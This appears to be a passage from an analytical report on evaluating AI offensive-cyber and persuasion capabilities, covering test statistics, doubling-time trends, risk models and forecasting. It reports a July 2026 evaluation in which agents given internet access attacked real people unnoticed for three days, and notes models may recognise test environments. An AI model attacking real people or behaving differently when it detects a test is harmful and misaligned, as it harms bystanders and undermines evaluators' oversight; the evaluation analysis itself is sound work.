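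GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, since a model that fails that often would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 straight successes, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. At the median price of $168 per run, 59 runs would cost about $10,000. AISI has released a tool called optstop that helps use such a budget well by running more tests where the uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

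Repeated runs on one network can give strong evidence about that network but only weak evidence about how the model does on others. Suppose a model can take over half of all company networks every time it tries and always fails on the rest. If an evaluator picks one network at random and runs the model on it 12 times, there is a 50% chance of 12 successes and a 50% chance of none. If the evaluator instead runs the model once on each of 12 randomly chosen networks, the chance of 12 successes is 1 in 4,096.

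Any quirk of a test network affects every run on it. The error in Zero Energy's router settings was part of the range, so repeating the test couldn't average it out. Testing on a single network can also rank two models in the wrong order. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, even though they were better overall. A few runs on each of several networks would usually be more informative than many runs on one, but the networks would cost far more to build.

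### Realism against containment

The easiest way to make a test realistic is to give the agent what an attacker would have. In July 2026, AISI gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, but these conditions also let the agents attack real people. A test without internet access would have been safer but might have understated the agents' ability.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) describes three changes: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of evaluations, and a reassessment of how AISI designs tests and their environments. By then AISI was able to resume most of its evaluations, though its security work was continuing.

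Restricting an agent's access probably reduces realism the most, because the agent may be unable to download a tool, look up a new flaw or deceive a person by email. Monitoring reduces it much less, because it needn't change what the agent can do until someone intervenes. Monitoring would also have shortened the July incident, which went unnoticed for three days.

Developers face the same choice in training. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's most advanced models now use a stored copy of the web. A model can read pages in the copy without affecting anyone, but the copy can't react as a real site would, for example by sending a password reset or blocking a suspicious visitor.

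Evaluators can imitate those reactions, as AISI did when it used language models to play the outsiders in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, but the imitation has to be good enough that the agent can't tell it's fake. Isolation can reveal that the agent is in a test, since few companies' computers are cut off from the internet. AISI's experiment with OpenClaw shows that closing off a network doesn't hide who built it. The safest tests may therefore be the easiest for models to recognise, and results from them need the most caution when they concern propensity.

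### Models that improve faster than the tests

A key takeaway from the National Academies' June 2026 expert consultation was that AI's cyber capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure them. This is partly because there is no accepted framework, and partly because generative AI's behaviour isn't clearly guaranteed, so even expert users can't fully predict what it will do. The consultation does not make formal findings, but AISI's experience supports this takeaway. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, longer than its earlier estimate of 4.7 months for time horizons to double.

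The National Academies compare the situation with the early internet, when companies could easily measure and demonstrate what new technology did but found security much harder to quantify and often neglected it. Similarly, an evaluator can show that an AI agent took over a network in five hours, but it is much harder to show how many real networks would have stopped the agent.

If new models quickly outperform those tested, a reassuring result should be relied on only for a limited time. An alarming result stays relevant for longer because later models will generally be at least as capable, although defences may also improve. Policymakers who wait for a precise measurement may get it only after the models tested are obsolete.

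### The same errors in persuasion trials

Persuasion trials can overstate the threat, as tests on undefended networks do, because researchers pay participants to attend to a message that many people would ignore. Researchers can correct for this by randomly choosing whom to offer a conversation, then measuring the effect on everyone who received the offer, including those who declined.

A short follow-up also tends to overstate the effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, most of the effect had faded within five to ten months. Longer follow-ups can be biased because the people who answer a second survey may differ from those who don't. Researchers can check whether those who answered and those who dropped out started with similar opinions, and whether equal shares of the treatment and control groups dropped out.

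Self-reported attitudes can overstate or understate persuasion. Some participants may guess what result the researchers want and answer accordingly. Random assignment doesn't remove this error, because only the treatment group has heard the argument. Others may be reluctant to admit that a chatbot changed their mind. Asking the question later in an apparently unrelated survey would reduce both problems. Measuring behaviour is better still, although giving away part of an unexpected £1 bonus is very different from voting.

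Other features of the trials understate the threat. Most trials test one conversation with a stranger, while a fake account could spend months befriending someone and have other accounts back it up. Researchers also have to protect their participants, so they can't properly test threats, blackmail or dangerous lies. And an average across all participants can hide a strong effect on the few people who might act violently.

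Extra computing power may matter less for persuasion than for hacking, because a chatbot may never get feedback on whether it changed a vote, while a hacking agent usually gets immediate feedback on whether a password worked. AISI suspects that extra computing power helps less when feedback is missing, delayed or unclear, and on a set of health questions, every model it tested stopped improving within its usual computing budget.

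Chance is a smaller problem in persuasion trials, which often have thousands of participants, but those participants may all be discussing the same subject. The eight-week trial of covert persuasion had 3,160 participants but covered only one issue, universal basic income, much as Zero Energy had many runs but only one network. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trials covered 707 issues, so they are a much better guide to political opinions in general. Adding 30,000 people to the covert trial would make the estimate for basic income more precise but leave the effect on views about immigration almost as uncertain.

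## From measured results to extreme cases

Tests measure how well particular models attack particular networks. Policymakers mostly need to know about next year's models, coordinated attacks on a hundred organisations at once, and harms far larger than any on record, so they have to extrapolate from the results. In each case, a modest change in one assumption can completely change the answer.

### Later models

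AISI bases its cyber time horizon on self-contained hacking tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, with 2.5 million tokens per task. This figure applies only to tasks like those in AISI's suite, and is inexact even for those, because models fail some tasks that people do quickly and complete others that people find hard.

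In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/*d*) in two years, which is 8 with the first estimate and about 34 with the second. Starting from 16 minutes, the slower trend leads to about 2 hours and the faster one to about 9 hours. In July 2026, ten months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, AISI estimated the leading models' horizon at roughly 2 hours under the same token limit. The slower trend, from November, would have taken almost two years to reach that level. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate analyses, but the slower trend was clearly too slow.

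Other groups have made similar estimates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 tasks and tested ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests on software engineering, a broader skill.

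| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | About 5 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 8 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | About 19 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | About 34 times |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | About 52 times |

Small uncertainties in the doubling time also compound. AISI's February estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months when it left out one model at a time. Over two years, doubling every 4.1 months gives 58-fold growth, while doubling every 5.0 months gives 28-fold growth. AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

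Token budgets affect Lyptus's figures too. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. That difference equals about ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate.

Combining different studies' figures into one trend is also a mistake. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) found that the best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert 6 minutes. Lyptus's equivalent figure for the best models of February 2026 was about three hours. Together, these figures would imply a thirtyfold rise in eight months, or a doubling every seven weeks, but each study alone found a doubling time of five to six months. Most of the jump therefore probably comes from differences in method. For example, Peters acknowledged in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025) that the earlier study gave each model only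 one attempt.

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview's lead may be a one-off jump, in which case later models will stay about seven months ahead of the old trend, or it may be the start of a steeper trend, in which case the gap will keep growing.

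Epoch AI couldn't establish a similar leap in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws at 21 major organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free model use to look for flaws, so some or all of the rise may have come from that spending, and projections based on these figures could be misleading. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, used Mythos, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had apparently already found most of the other flaws.

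To forecast when criminals will be able to use an AI capability without safeguards, analysts also need to know how far downloadable models lag behind the leading models. AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models, so an organisation that assumed it had ten months to prepare might have only four.

### From one success to many

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, without retries, completes only about 3% of 32-step attacks, as noted earlier. Changing either number makes a large difference:

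| Reliability per step | 7 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 3% |
| 99% | 93% | 72% |

The steps in an attack usually aren't independent, so we can't conclude from the first row that long attacks are nearly impossible, or from the second that a small improvement makes them routine.

One reason is that agents recover from errors. If an agent that succeeds at a step 90% of the time can notice a failure and make one more independent attempt, its success rate for that step rises to 99% (1 − 0.1²). A single retry per step would raise the success rate of a 32-step attack from 3% to 72%. Company tests suggest that newer models are much better at whole attacks. On a test from Irregular that includes recovering from failures, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and GPT-6 Astra 59%.

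Several steps can also succeed or fail for the same reason. A model that understands how a company manages its passwords may complete several steps easily, while one that misreads the network may fail all of them. A better calculation uses the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. SaferAI, an organisation that builds quantitative models of AI risk, does this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, but its risk models still treat each step as either succeeding or failing. An intruder may complete a step but leave a trace that makes a later one fail.

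Repeated attempts raise the same problem. Five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). But a failed attempt can alert defenders. If each failure has a 50% chance of alerting them and ending the campaign, the chance of at least one success falls to about 46%.

Most defences assume that skilled attackers are rare, an assumption Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls "attacker scarcity". Agents weaken this assumption. Coordinated attacks are still difficult because they have to succeed against many targets, but a moderate improvement in the chance of success against each target can make a very unlikely campaign very likely. Suppose an attacker has to disable at least 50 out of 100 targets, and the outcomes are independent. If the chance of success against each target is 40%, the attacker has about a 3% chance of reaching 50.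 If it is 60%, the attacker has about a 98% chance.

Staying hidden is also harder with more targets. If the chance of discovery at each of 100 targets is 1%, the whole campaign stays secret 37% of the time, but at 5% this falls to less than 1% of the time. For the kind of large grid attack GovAI analysed, evaluators would learn more from measuring how often agents get caught than from raising their success rate on one network from 90% to 95%.

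Nor can the effect of a swarm of fake accounts be estimated by multiplying the effect of one account. Many of the accounts will reach the same readers, who may already have changed their views as much as they are willing to. But a false appearance of consensus could make the accounts more persuasive together, and the one-to-one trials don't show which effect is larger.

### From small harms to catastrophes

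No known cyberattack has come close to causing $100 billion in damage. If an event has a constant annual probability and hasn't happened in *n* years, that probability is below roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Thirty years without such an attack would put the annual probability below about 10%. At that upper limit, the chance of at least one in the next decade would be about 65%.

Past years are also a poor guide if the causes have changed. AISI didn't see a model complete one of its simulated company attacks until 2026. If only one year resembles the future, a year without a catastrophe is consistent with an annual probability as high as 95%. That is only an upper limit, and the true probability could be one in ten thousand. To distinguish between these possibilities, analysts need other evidence, such as what an attack would require.

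One alternative is to extrapolate from smaller attacks. Suppose NotPetya was the only $10 billion attack in 30 years. If attacks ten times as large are ten times as rare, a $100 billion attack should happen about once in 300 years. If they are three times as rare, the estimate is once in 90 years, and if they are a hundred times as rare, once in 3,000 years. A single event isn't enough to tell how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger.

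This method also assumes that large attacks work the same way as small ones. That is fairly plausible for worms but much less so for attacks on the grid, where the gap between past attacks and the one people fear is far wider.

Extreme cases matter even when they are very unlikely. SaferAI's researchers think the damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare, enormous losses account for much of the average loss. They recommend modelling these losses separately because experts find them hard to judge by intuition.

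Damage also doesn't rise in proportion to ability, partly because defenders can use the same tools. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found nine arguments in the literature that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that in November 2026 software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks that used those flaws. The rise may still come, because some organisations will be slow to install the fixes.

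Damage can also jump when AI removes the last obstacle. In SaferAI's risk model of attacks on large infrastructure, the estimators thought that the AI of late 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to solve every task in two hacking benchmarks probably could. As AI improved in the risk model, the number of attackers grew more for large infrastructure than for small. But successful attacks on large targets grew less, so a forecast based on attempts alone would overstate the harm to large operators.

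Elections are an extreme example of harm being out of proportion to an attacker's ability. A campaign that shifts the result by one percentage point can decide a very close race but won't change the winner in a landslide. Predicting how much harm a campaign will do therefore requires a forecast of how close the vote will be, as well as good estimates of the campaign's persuasiveness and reach.

### The cost of each error

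Overstating a threat can send money to the wrong defences. A small utility that prepares for a week-long national blackout may still have the default passwords that attackers exploited in several 2026 attacks. False alarms also damage credibility. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin revisited an explainer video that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had published a few days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and put the chance that Mythos' abilities had been overstated at 50/50. Reconsidering a warning in public is good practice, but officials who have heard several exaggerated warnings may ignore the next one, even if it is right.

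Reassuring results, however, can quickly go out of date. In June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026)). After two models solved AISI's hardest range in December, Britain's NCSC considered risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. Tests can become outdated even faster. David Slater of the security company Armadin said its agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that such tests were still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment (Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026)).

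Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a threat depends on the decision. A company that installs updates faster because of an exaggerated warning loses little, but a government that permanently restricts what researchers may publish for the same reason could do lasting harm with no benefit. Strong evidence is therefore more important for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse.

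### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

Forecasters can measure their calibration only if their claims can turn out to be false. The NCSC's two-year forecast of AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure is much more useful than a warning about "the future" because it has a deadline, but it doesn't specify how serious the attacks have to be. Swiss infrastructure operators have already suffered break-ins assisted by AI agents without significant disruption. Similar break-ins in Britain would make the forecast true without showing whether attackers can use AI to cut off a water supply. A better forecast would set a minimum level of harm and name who will judge whether the attackers used AI.

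One way to score forecasts is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 80% scores 0.64 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, because it requires checking whether about 80% of a forecaster's 80% claims come true. Nobody can collect enough forecasts about $100 billion attacks to do this.

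That is another reason to use lower damage thresholds, besides GovAI's reasons for preferring $10 billion. Attacks that cost $10 million or interrupt a service for a day are common enough for evaluators to score many forecasts within a few years. Forecasters who do badly on those attacks deserve less trust about catastrophes, though even those who do well may still be wrong about events that work differently.

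Conditional forecasts are harder to score. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median estimate of total annual damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, if an AI that could develop elite exploits became widely available. In any given year such an AI either is or isn't widely available, so nobody can observe the difference in damage between the two scenarios. The experts also disagreed about which policies on releasing and safeguarding models would reduce the risk most, and even a perfectly calibrated damage estimate would not have settled that disagreement.

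### Models that join test scores to harm

SaferAI's risk models are an attempt to connect test scores to expected damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method. For each type of attack, the basic calculation is:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

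The researchers first estimate each factor without AI. They then ask experts how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

SaferAI applied this to nine types of attack. In seven, the AI of late 2025 raised the estimate of expected damage. In the other two, it lowered the estimate, partly because the estimators thought the AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine attack types.

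These results are weak evidence about the actual size of the risk. Nine security experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies, and their work took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts. Where SaferAI could compare the two groups, the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. In its risk models, SaferAI also assumes that defences stay the same. It advises against using its exact figures for decisions and, in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, acknowledges that it hasn't yet checked them against real incidents.

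Its researchers defend the attempt by pointing to nuclear safety. In 1975, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first systematic estimates of the probability of reactor accidents. The commission partly rejected the study's findings in 1979, but the study had concluded that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident developed from such events. The estimates were imperfect but useful, because critics could see and dispute each assumption.

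The comparison has limits because, unlike a reactor valve, attackers and defenders respond to incentives. One critic in the article's comments argued that profitable attacks will attract many more attackers, while heavy losses will make defenders improve. The critic would ask experts to estimate total damage directly, so that their estimates could account for these reactions. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts may each imagine a different scenario when asked such a broad question. The researchers would like to use both methods and compare the results. This seems sensible, because a large gap between the two answers would show that one of them had left something out.

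### Indicators fixed in advance

An indicator is most useful if evaluators define it before they see the result. Otherwise, sceptics can demand a harder test each time a model passes one, and alarmed people can treat any new score as decisive.

OpenAI had defined a "Critical" threshold for hacking before it tested GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also does so if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Astra's results in OpenAI's first tests were strong enough that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

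The definition still leaves room for argument about "many" and "hardened", which AISI and Irregular may understand differently. A stricter indicator would name the systems, how many of them the model must break into and in how many attempts. It also shouldn't depend on difficulty labels alone, because a model can do better on challenges labelled hard than on those labelled medium. On Irregular's tests with real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the highest level.

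### One claim, from test to decision

A testable version of the claim that AI will let amateurs cut off America's water would be that, by the end of 2027, people with no industrial training will use AI agents to interrupt supply for at least a day at ten or more US water systems within one week. Predicting this requires all three extrapolations, because it concerns future models, several targets and more harm than taking over an office network.

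To test part of the claim, evaluators could choose 12 small water systems at random and rebuild their networks and controls in a laboratory. Each copy would have an operator who could switch to manual control. Amateurs would then attack each copy using a downloadable model, while a comparison group used ordinary tools. Before starting, the evaluators would announce what results would support the claim, such as day-long outages at four or more of the 12 copies attacked with the model and at most two in the comparison group.

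Suppose the amateurs with AI succeed four times in twelve and the comparison group succeeds once. The AI group's success rate is then one in three, with a plausible range of about 14% to 61%. This result meets the standard set in advance, but the rate is only the chance that an attack succeeds once someone attempts it. A town deciding what to spend also needs to know how often attacks happen.

In July 2026, attackers targeted over 100 of the country's 152,000 public water systems. If every month were like that, the average system would have about a 0.8% chance of being targeted in a given year and about a 0.26% chance of an outage. If an outage cost the town $1 million, the town's expected loss would be about $2,600 a year, or between $1,100 and $4,800 over the test's plausible range.

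Suppose the town has two options, and assume, generously, that either would remove the whole risk. Replacing default passwords and taking controllers off the internet costs $1,000 a year, which is worth paying anywhere in that range. Round-the-clock monitoring costs $20,000, which isn't worth paying even at the top of the range. A more precise test would not change either decision.

At the central estimate, monitoring would become worthwhile if attackers targeted about 760 systems a month, so a state agency could announce now that it would pay for monitoring at that point. That estimate is an average, and a town whose controllers are already on the internet faces much higher risk than one whose controllers aren't. A national government should act before attacks reach that level, because simultaneous outages would leave towns competing for the same engineers and bottled water. Evaluators would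 also need to repeat the test whenever a much stronger downloadable model appeared, which at the 2026 pace could be within months.
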